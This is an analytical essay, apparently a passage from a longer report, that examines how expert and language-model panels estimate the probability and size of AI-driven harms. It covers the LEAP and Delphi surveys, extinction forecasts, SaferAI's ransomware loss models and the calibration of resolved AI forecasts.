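
The curve also covers more than deaths and financial losses. The scale includes ten kinds of harm, among them damage to privacy, civil rights and democracy, and experts had to use the highest level reached by any kind of harm. Some of the 21.5% may therefore represent a "total surveillance state" in which nobody dies. If the experts followed this rule, the panel gave at most 21.5% to a loss of $100 billion or more, and possibly much less.

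The study's 95% confidence interval for the 21.5% average, from 16.9% to 26.4%, measures how much that average might change with a different sample of experts, so the interval would be narrower if thousands took part. It isn't a range for the harm or for any one expert's probability.

### Comparing the two panels

Multiplying the panel's 62% by the 25% chance that the event happens by 2031 gives about 16%, or roughly 3% a year. This is a rough figure, because the product of two medians isn't generally the median of the products. Still, it allows a comparison with the Delphi:

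| | LEAP, Wave 9 | Delphi, business as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion, or a comparable intangible harm |
| Cause | Any AI-driven event | One of 24 risks at a time |
| Deadline | 2031 | September 2030 |
| Summary | Product of medians | Mean |
| Probability | About 16% | 21.5% for the highest risk |

The two numbers are similar, although the LEAP probability should be much higher. The LEAP question has a much lower threshold for deaths, a later deadline and no restriction on the type of risk. The Delphi probability of at least one of the 24 catastrophes must be at least as high as the probability of the most likely one. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their results this way,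 because they didn't ask for the joint probability and the risks are probably correlated.

The gap looks even wider for deaths alone. The LEAP experts gave a 0.08% to 1% chance, depending on the scenario, of a catastrophe by 2030 that kills 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. If the whole 16% refers to 50 deaths, and the exceedance probability falls as a power of the death toll between 50 and 800 million, the chance of more than a million deaths is between 0.7% and 3%. This is a crude interpolation between answers to different questions, but the result is far below 21.5%.

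Part of the gap may come from comparing means with medians. If ten experts gave catastrophic harm 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 80 points, their mean would be 21.5 but their median only 10. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed most over how many points to give the catastrophic level, so the real answers may be just as skewed. The data are public, so anyone could calculate the medians. The means would still be valid, because the mean of the experts' distributions is an equal-weight linear pool, which did much better than quantile averaging in Cooke's tests, and because a median can hide a minority who expect a disaster.

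Intangible harms could explain much of the 18.0% for concentration of power and the 12.8% for false information, both of which can reach the top level without killing anyone. They explain less of the 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons, where deaths and financial losses are the obvious harms.

For risks such as cybercrime, the five-year total may matter more than any single incident. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a catastrophic outcome as "an event", but the experts were judging the harm from each risk over five years. At the 2025 rate, cybercrime reported to the FBI would add up to $105 billion over five years without any single large incident. AI is responsible for only part of this, but an expert who added up ordinary fraud and hacking worldwide could easily reach the catastrophic level. The LEAP question is about a single event, so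 these losses wouldn't count.

The choice of panel probably matters too. Some of the Delphi experts nominated themselves through a public form, and experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both may over-represent people who are especially worried. Some risks also had few raters. Environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, had only 34.

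LEAP invited people from lists of leading researchers, conferences and companies, but it had a similar problem. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that often works on catastrophic risks, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of the respondents. Giving them less weight hardly changed the results of the first three surveys. The superforecasters, who aren't AI specialists, also gave the 50-death event a higher probability than the experts did. So a less worried panel might not give lower answers to every question about harm.

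Finally, the bins may have raised the probabilities. An expert with no idea how bad a risk is might spread 100 points evenly over the five levels, which gives catastrophe a 20% chance. If a third of the experts did this and the rest gave catastrophe 5%, the average would be 10%. In laboratory experiments, people gave an outcome more probability when the experimenter split its bin in two.

But raters spreading their points evenly can't account for all of the results. The catastrophe estimate for competitive pressure between AI developers fell from 16.6% to about 7% with mitigations, while someone who always spread the points evenly would have given 20% in both scenarios. Such raters could have made up at most 35% of the total in the second scenario, and only if everyone else gave catastrophe no points. One expert on discrimination explained giving 70 points to substantial harm, 30 to severe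 harm and none to catastrophe.

To measure the effect of the bins, a survey could have half of the experts use the five levels and ask the other half directly for the chance of losses above $100 billion. The result could matter for policy, since MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, says that most risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level, and note that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it.

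### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's first report misstated what one of its survey questions had asked. The report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer there, then explained the difference.

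An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance might think that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% will choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. Because the institute scores the question by squared error, the expert's best answer is 36%. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

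At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably misread it too. Nobody can tell how many answers were probabilities and how many were shares of votes.

The institute corrected the report but defended the question, because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, whereas a vote gives a clear result for scoring the forecasts. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that the panel's collective view is more trustworthy than any one expert's, and that the report's main findings don't depend on this question. titotal largely accepted the last point, but suggested first asking experts for their own probability, then separately asking them to forecast the panel's vote. That seems right, because most readers want the experts' own probabilities.

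The mistake doesn't affect the 62%, which is the probability of an event. But it makes the scenario forecasts harder to use, because combining them requires a probability for each scenario. If we ignore the "moderate" scenario, the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be 0.29% with a 23% chance of rapid progress, and 0.12% with a 4% chance.

### Extinction-scale probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute had already elicited much smaller probabilities in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. Participants gave separate probabilities for extinction and for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, each by several deadlines. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the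 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and specialists have since done about equally well on 38 short-term questions.

The superforecasters and experts were much further apart on extinction. According to the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the experts put it at 6%. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.38%. For the period to 2030, the superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.0001% (one in a million) chance of AI-caused extinction.

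Asking about two levels of harm gives two points on the exceedance curve, which shows something about the shape of the tail. The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, and their median for extinction was about a sixth of that. For 2030, the extinction median was only a hundredth of the catastrophe median. They apparently thought that an early AI catastrophe would very probably leave survivors, but that a later one might well cause extinction. These ratios are only approximate because they divide one median by another, but a single question about "doom" couldn't have revealed the pattern.

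The probabilities themselves are much harder to trust. Karger said in the interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Prizes for accuracy can't help much, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. If extinction doesn't happen, the squared-error penalties for forecasts of 1% and 6% are 0.0001 and 0.0036, so even the larger penalty is very small.

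Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the analyst combines the answers. If 95 out of 100 people say 0.01% and five say 10%, the mean is 0.51%, more than 50 times the median. The median can be just as unstable when a group is divided. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI debated the question at length. The sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.1%, and the "concerned" group put it at 25%. If a panel had 11 people at each figure, adding one person at either figure would move the median to that figure but change the mean by only about half a percentage point.

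### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that some of this disagreement comes from asking for a probability at all. The paper, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the example of a die with only three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who had to name a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that number wouldn't show that half of the die is unknown.

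Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C

plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

With these formulas, the sceptics and the concerned group could have the same belief in catastrophe even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250:

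| Group | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

In this example, the two groups find the evidence for a catastrophe equally weak. They differ in how much evidence they see against one and in how much they think they don't know. The values are Lohn's hypotheticals, and nobody asked the participants for theirs. Two more questions would have been enough to find out: how certain are you that this will happen, and how certain are you that it won't?

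Such answers are very hard to check, which is their main drawback for tail estimates. If an expert gives 1,000 different events a belief of 0.0005 and a plausibility of 0.9985, almost any number of them could happen without contradicting the expert. By contrast, if 200 of 1,000 true values exceeded their stated 95th percentiles, that would clearly show overconfidence. An insurer also can't set a premium from a range that runs from almost zero to almost one.

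The results also depend heavily on how the analyst combines the experts' beliefs. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming and that experts have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities. Lohn responds that accuracy isn't the main purpose and that the measures help people think and talk about risk more clearly.

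A wide range between an expert's quantiles can reflect either chance or ignorance, and Lohn's questions can separate the two. An analyst could ask them about several loss thresholds. For next year's worst AI incident, one expert might answer:

| Loss above | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 10% | 40% |
| $10 billion | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1% | 10% |
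| $100 billion | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0% | 3% |

The loss with a 5% chance of being exceeded is between $1 billion and $10 billion using belief, and between $10 billion and $100 billion using plausibility. The expert could then also give an ordinary 95th percentile, which the analyst can score, and explain where it falls between the two. Publishing each expert's pair of curves separately would be best, because Lohn warns that belief and plausibility may no longer be lower and upper limits on a probability once an analyst combines experts who disagree.

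## Elicited ranges inside models of AI-enabled losses

An analyst can also ask experts about the parts of a loss and multiply the answers. For crime that uses AI, the usual parts are the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each group attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from each successful attack. If 20 groups each make 100 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected loss is 20 × 100 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $100 million a year. If AI doubles all four figures, the loss rises sixteenfold to $1.6 billion, though no single answer would look alarming.

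Experts are unsure of every part of the model, so they give a range for each. A computer draws one value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. This produces a distribution of totals with a 95th percentile that no expert stated. Whether that percentile is meaningful depends on the ranges and on how the simulation combines them.

### From one probability to fifty ranges

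The nonprofit SaferAI has developed this approach in three papers. The first, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), reports a small pilot in which cybersecurity specialists estimated one part of an attack, the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating malware. The team told them the chance was 25% for a group without AI. The specialists then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, and for each one estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI could solve. They gave single probabilities, not ranges. Seven people answered every question in a two-hour online workshop, and the team excluded two who had misread the question. For an AI that could solve nearly all of Cybench, the estimates ranged from 40% to 65%.

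The specialists worked in two groups, whose views diverged. One group argued that many criminals have little technical skill, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development is messier than the puzzles. Discussion brought people closer together within each group, and one member's estimate for the easiest task went from 75% to 30%, but it couldn't narrow the gap between the groups. Running only one group would have given the impression of a fairly united panel.

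*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) modelled nine kinds of attack in full. Human experts gave estimates for only one, ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals steal or lock a firm's data and demand payment. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine accepted. They followed the two-round IDEA protocol and answered in the four-step format. The experts had to estimate each of the model's ten factors at five levels of AI capability, which makes 50 ranges, or 200 numbers, in each round.

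The team fitted a beta distribution to each probability because it can be bounded between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it used a PERT distribution, a beta distribution rescaled to run between a lowest and a highest possible value. Each simulation run picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's ranges, so the combined result is an equal-weight linear pool of the nine experts' totals.

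Keeping each expert's answers together makes a large difference to the tail. Suppose one of two experts gives figures ten times higher than the other's for the number of groups, the attempts and the damage. If the simulation draws all three figures from the same expert, half of the totals are 1,000 times the lower expert's total, but if it picks an expert separately for each factor, only an eighth are that high.

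### Where the experts disagreed

The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues note that the scale may partly explain this, because a probability can't exceed 1 but the number of attackers has no fixed limit. The wider disagreement about quantities still means that the upper tail of the total comes mostly from them.

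The distribution of the total had a heavier upper tail at higher levels of AI capability, and was so skewed that its mean lay above its 75th percentile. The heavier tail seems sensible, because nobody has seen what criminals would do with a system that solves every task in the benchmark. But a heavy tail in a mixture can also come from a single expert, and here each of the nine supplies 11% of the simulated totals. If one expert's totals all lie above everybody else's, the panel's 95th percentile is the value that this expert thinks has a 45% chance of being exceeded. It would help to also publish the 95th percentile with each expert left out in turn.

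A more basic problem with reading these percentiles as losses in a bad year is that the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about an average, such as the mean damage per successful attack, rather than how much damage varies from one attack to the next. An expert who was certain that attacks cost $1 million on average would give a range of zero width, even if most attacks cost almost nothing and one in 10,000 cost $10 billion. According to the panel, then, the *average* annual loss has a 5% chance of exceeding the simulated 95th percentile. An insurer who wants the loss that will be exceeded in one year in 20 needs a different number, which could be higher or lower.

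Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in the companion paper on method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and say that it probably leads them to underestimate total risk when losses have a fat tail. They recommend modelling the tail separately. The December study adds that decision-makers may prefer the probability that losses will exceed a given amount to an expected loss.

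### The top of a PERT curve

PERT makes the tail shorter still, ending it at a maximum value, b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the minimum and m is the most likely value. SaferAI uses the expert's best guess as m, reasoning that people asked for one tend to give the most likely value. It then searches numerically for the a and b that best fit the expert's range.

The PERT curve is most lopsided when the most likely value is also the lowest. The chance of exceeding a point that lies a fraction x of the way from the minimum a to the maximum b is then (1 − x)⁵. This falls to 5% at x = 0.45, so the 95th percentile is almost halfway from a to b. So in any PERT curve without negative values, the largest possible loss is at most 2.2 times the 95th percentile.

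Say an expert's best guess for the damage from one attack is $1 million, with a 95th percentile of $10 million. The table compares the most lopsided PERT curve that fits these answers with a lognormal curve that treats the best guess as the median:

| Curve | Median | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERT | $3.6 million | $4.3 million | $16 million | $21 million |
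| Lognormal | $1 million | $2.7 million | $76 million | No limit |

PERT gives the higher mean but a much lower 99.9th percentile. A reader who checked only the expected loss might think it the more cautious choice. The expert also never gave the upper bound of $21 million. The computer calculated it to make the curve pass through $10 million.

### Agreement with the group is not calibration

Murray and colleagues had no true values to compare the ranges with, so they compared the experts with each other. For every estimate, they measured the width of the expert's range and the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's average. They reasoned that an expert who has the same information as the group but is far from its average should be less certain and give a wider range. They then calculated the rank correlation between width and distance for each expert. The correlations ranged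 from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

The low scores suggest that some experts took little account of how unusual their views were. But a high score isn't evidence that an expert's 95th percentiles are right. If eight experts put next year's number of attackers near 30, the ninth says 200 with a narrow range, and the answer turns out to be 190, the ninth loses points despite making the best forecast on the panel. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the truth.

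Some of the correlation may also come from differences in scale between the factors. Both measures are plain differences, so both are small for a probability and large for a ransom in dollars. If the calculation runs across all the factors at once, an expert who always gave a range of plus or minus 50% would probably get a respectable score without thinking about the group. Dividing both measures by the group's average would remove most of this effect.

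### Many narrow questions or one broad one

The argument for splitting a loss into parts is that people know about the parts. An expert asked only for the total must consider the number of attackers, their skill and the victims' defences at once, and multiply them intuitively. Asking about each part separately also shows which one affects the total most and where people disagree.

Murray and colleagues give a fair account of the case against their own method, which splits a broad question into narrower ones. An expert answering a broad question such as "Will this attacker get in?" can draw on everything that has worked in the past, including routes that nobody wrote down, whereas a detailed model includes only the routes that the modellers thought of. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms when they answer narrow questions, so that the product of their answers doesn't describe any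 attack that could happen. Their rule is to stop splitting when choosing the sub-steps would add more error than it removes, which is usually the case when there are data on the outcome but not on the mechanism.

SaferAI's model makes no allowance for routes it leaves out, and their effect is easy to underestimate. If the listed routes give an attacker a 30% chance of success and unlisted ones would independently give 20%, the true chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

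Small errors also compound over many steps, as in the nuclear estimates. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of success, the overall chance is 11%. At 90% per step, it is 35%. An expert could hardly justify choosing 90% over 80% for any one step, but making that choice for all ten roughly triples the overall estimate.

Multiplying the average success rates of each step can underestimate an attack's overall chance of success when the steps are dependent. Suppose that half of attackers are skilled and pass each of five steps 90% of the time, while the rest pass each step 30% of the time. The average attacker passes any one step 60% of the time, and multiplying 0.6 by itself five times gives 8%. But the true success rate is 30%, because nearly everyone who reaches the last steps is skilled. SaferAI asks experts to assume that the attacker has completed the previous step. This fixes the problem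 if they remember that such an attacker is more likely to be skilled, but they may not always do so when filling in 50 ranges.

No such instruction links the quantities. More criminals would presumably try an attack that works more often, but Murray and colleagues leave this connection out to keep the model simple. If four lognormal factors each have a 95th percentile three times their median and vary independently, the 95th percentile of their product is 9 times its median and the mean is 2.4 times the median. If the factors rise and fall together, those figures are 81 and 35. Real factors lie in between, so a model that assumes independence can get both the expected loss and the tail badly wrong.

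None of this makes a single broad question better. An expert who can't multiply four uncertain quantities on paper won't do it well by intuition, and answers to the surveys of total harm were hard to interpret. Asking both ways would take little extra effort. After the narrow questions, the analyst could ask each expert for a 95th percentile of the total, show them the simulated one, and ask them to explain any large difference. This would give experts a chance to point out a missing route or two factors that move together.

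### Language models as simulated experts

A human panel for one scenario takes up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of skills. For its other eight scenarios, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists. One human expert then checked the answers for plausibility.

On the ransomware scenario, which both panels covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so a panel whose estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each 50% too low produces a total one-eighth of the correct figure. In the full model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

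The simulated experts' tails were also narrower. They agreed more with each other, and their uncertainty didn't grow steadily with AI capability as the humans' did. In the scenarios for espionage and for ransomware against large firms, access to the AI systems of the time even seemed to lower the expected loss. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that clumsy AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to the shape of their ranges. The figures for a world without AI had long, lopsided ranges, which the language model often replaced with short, symmetrical ones. For example, if a PERT curve from $0.1 million to $10 million with a peak at $1 million becomes one from $0.5 million to $1.5 million with the same peak, the mean falls from $2.35 million to $1 million. AI then appears to reduce losses even though the best guess is unchanged.

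Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels more thoroughly. Copies of a language model play five invented specialists, who give estimates and reasons. Another copy summarises these without names, and the specialists revise their estimates. Because the quantities in a risk model have no known answers, Lorenz and Fritz started with quantities that do. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and had the panel predict it from the other agents' scores. On three benchmarks, panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other agents' scores was off by 12 to 20. The models had not simply memorised the results, since their errors were about three to four times larger when they had to recall Cybench scores without any context.

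These best guesses are good, but the ranges around them were much worse, containing the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated intervals. Benchmark scores also can't exceed 100%, so the upper end of their range is easier to estimate than that of a financial loss.

They then repeated both of SaferAI's elicitations. In the pilot, the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of the more worried group. In the ransomware study the simulated panels again matched the humans fairly well on probabilities and came apart on counts. These are the median answers for the most capable AI, with the number of attempts per year worked out from them:

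| Panel | Criminal groups | Attempts per group | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Nine human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The product of two medians is only a rough guide, but a factor of 19 between two language models is too large to dismiss. SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower estimates than the humans, while here one model gave far higher ones, so no general correction applies. Lorenz and Fritz found no explanation in the models' written reasons. Both models listed the same limits on the number of attackers, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but gave very different numbers for them.

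The wording of a question explained one other gap between the simulated and human panels. According to the briefing for the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is $550,000. The question asked for the mean ransom. Four of the five specialists in each simulated panel started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000, while the humans started from $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated specialist started within 6% of the human figure. A human panel could misread a question in the same way, and would be far more expensive to reconvene.

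The second round of the original version illustrates why consensus proves little. One of the Opus specialists had read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After seeing that the panel's mean was $254,000, it described itself as an outlier and lowered its answer to $275,000. Across the study, discussion shrank the average difference between specialists running on the same model from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, but shrank the difference between models only from 4.8 to 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by the disagreement between different models.

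They also reran the 2019 ice-sheet elicitation. The models may have seen the published results in training, but for 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm of sea-level rise, roughly half the human panel's 120 mm. Adding satellite observations made after the original study lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%. It is unclear whether that is the right amount, but an analyst could not have reconvened the original panel so easily. One rerun of the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11.

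Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Either way, their low price suggests using a simulated panel to test a questionnaire before the human experts see it. An analyst who reads the panel's reasons may catch an ambiguous question.

### Cooke's weights for language models

Since language models differ so much, an analyst might want to weight them by their record. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tried this on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. Each model divided 100% probability among the possible answers. They used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seed questions and tested the combined answers on the rest.

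They call the method Cooke-style, but unlike the classical model described earlier, it has no bins and no separate information score. A model's weight depends on the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the right answers. In the standard version, the weight is proportional to the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model that gives 90% to the right answer on five questions has a geometric mean of 0.9. If it gives just 1% to the right answer on one of the five, the mean drops to 0.37, so a single confident mistake reduces its weight by more than half.

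With seven models of mixed quality, these weights raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro to 87.8%, from 83.8% with equal weights. The best single model scored 88.0%. With three strong models, the gain was two percentage points. The weights helped most when Zheng and Zhang added deliberately bad experts to the panel, including some that were reliable in most subjects but confidently wrong in one.

This is evidence that seed questions can identify an unreliable language model. It doesn't carry over directly to tail quantiles, because the questions were multiple-choice and didn't require estimating how large anything might be. The obvious next experiment is to ask language models for 95th and 99th percentiles of quantities that became known after their training. Models could answer the 299 questions needed to check a 99th percentile, which is more than any human panel would tolerate. The questions would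 have to come from many unrelated events and periods so that one bad quarter didn't determine the result.

### Losses that nobody has put in the model

All these estimates are conditional on a list of scenarios. SaferAI's method paper gives an example in which types of attacker, target and attack combine into 560 possibilities. SaferAI models nine, preferring combinations with a historical record. Murray and colleagues concede that this biases the selection towards familiar attacks, but think it may be justified for the next 12 months. Over a longer period, the omitted scenarios could account for most of the far tail.

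*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate losses from catastrophes that have never happened. One team writes detailed accounts of such catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the cycle starts again. The paper supports this process with a mathematical model in which events move from unimagined to imagined to observed. In that model, under assumptions about the cost of writing and assessing scenarios, the process gives better-calibrated estimates than relying on past events alone.

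The precedent is the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which in 2024 asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. This detail removes most disputes about what the question means. But the insurers only had to estimate what the bomb would cost them if it went off. Underwriters of AI catastrophes would also have to estimate how likely the event is, which is much harder.

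Adding scenarios to the library can inflate the estimated risk. If underwriters give each of 20 catastrophes a chance of one in 1,000 a year, the library implies about a 2% chance that at least one occurs. Twenty more scenarios would double this, even if they were variations on the first twenty. In the laboratory, splitting a bin raised the total probability people gave it, and splitting a catastrophe into several scenarios could do the same. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to temper pessimism too, because an underwriter has to put a number on an implausible scenario and the number may be tiny. One safeguard would be to ask the underwriters for the total probability of a loss above $10 billion from any cause, and see whether it keeps rising as the writers add scenarios.

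### Untested experts

None of SaferAI's three papers reports scoring its experts on seed questions. The method paper mentions "simple calibration exercises" but gives no scores, and the simulation draws on every expert equally often. Other groups may have tested their experts on AI incidents, but SaferAI's is the only work covered here that puts elicited ranges through a full loss model, and nobody knows how often the truth exceeds its experts' upper bounds.

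SaferAI ran one check with known answers, on a reviewer instead of the panel. The team secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, along with their supporting arguments, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer questioned all three. For one step, the team had raised the most likely value from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. This shows that a specialist can notice a large error in a familiar probability. Murray and colleagues don't publish the reviewer's comments on the nine genuine values, so it is hard to tell how much the reviewer was simply inclined to object. The test also didn't include quantities, which the experts disagreed about most.

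Murray and colleagues propose registering predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out parts of an attack. They also hope to compare their forecasts with the attack statistics that security firms collect, though it will be difficult to tell which caused what because AI and crime are changing at the same time. Reporting on the 22-expert workshop on AI risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues list which elicitation method to use and how to measure a model's quality among the field's unresolved questions, and state that they don't attempt to answer them.

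Experts could answer seed questions without waiting for any of this. Lorenz and Fritz's hidden benchmark scores would suit human experts as well as simulated ones, provided the scores weren't public yet. The scores resemble the evidence that SaferAI's experts reasoned from. For the quantities, a panel could forecast next quarter's median ransom payment, or how many victims ransomware groups will name on their websites in that quarter. The experts could give a 95th percentile for each, and the first results would arrive soon after the quarter ended.

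## AI forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of AI progress are starting to build a track record, which forecasts of AI harm still lack. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But enough forecasts have come due for an analyst to start asking whether AI experts' ranges are too narrow, shifted to one side, or both. True values should fall on both sides of ranges that are too narrow, but mostly on one side of ranges that are shifted.

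### Four AI results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that participants had put on four AI results:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
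| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are the chances of doing at least that well, the MATH score was at the superforecasters' 91st percentile and the MMLU score at their 93rd. Of the four results, only the Olympiad result would fall outside the superforecasters' 5th-to-95th percentile range, and none would fall outside the experts'. But all four were on the high side for both groups, which looks more like forecasts that were too low overall than ranges that were too narrow.

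Four results on the same side are weaker evidence of poor calibration than they seem, because rapid improvement in language models drove all four. If the questions were independent, all four results would land in the top 20.1% of a well-calibrated panel's forecasts about once in 600 times. If a single cause decided all of them, this would happen one time in five, which is probably closer to the true chance.

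The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did on all of these questions, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

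### Seven forecasts for the end of 2025

The tournament results don't include ranges, but a later survey collected some. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which 421 people answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI published the results. Most respondents found the survey through social media and a newsletter, and about three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, from their 10th to their 90th percentile.

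| Question | Value shown to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 13.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 13.0% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 30.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 14.2% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 23.5% |
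| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 42.3% |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 27.0% |

Across all seven questions, 77.5% of the 906 ranges contained the true value, which is close to the intended 80% and much better than in most laboratory experiments. But there were only seven true values, and only 35% to 39% of the people who answered a question gave a valid range. Those who did may be more used to thinking in probabilities than the rest.

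Epoch AI doesn't report how many ranges were too low and how many too high, but the medians give some indication. At least half of the respondents had a best guess for revenue of $16 billion or less, so they could miss $30.4 billion only by setting the upper end of their range too low. Most of the ranges that missed on revenue were therefore probably too low. The same reasoning suggests that most misses were ranges set too low on Cybench and too high on public concern. If so, the respondents' ranges were about wide enough on average, but were shifted too low on some questions and too high on others.

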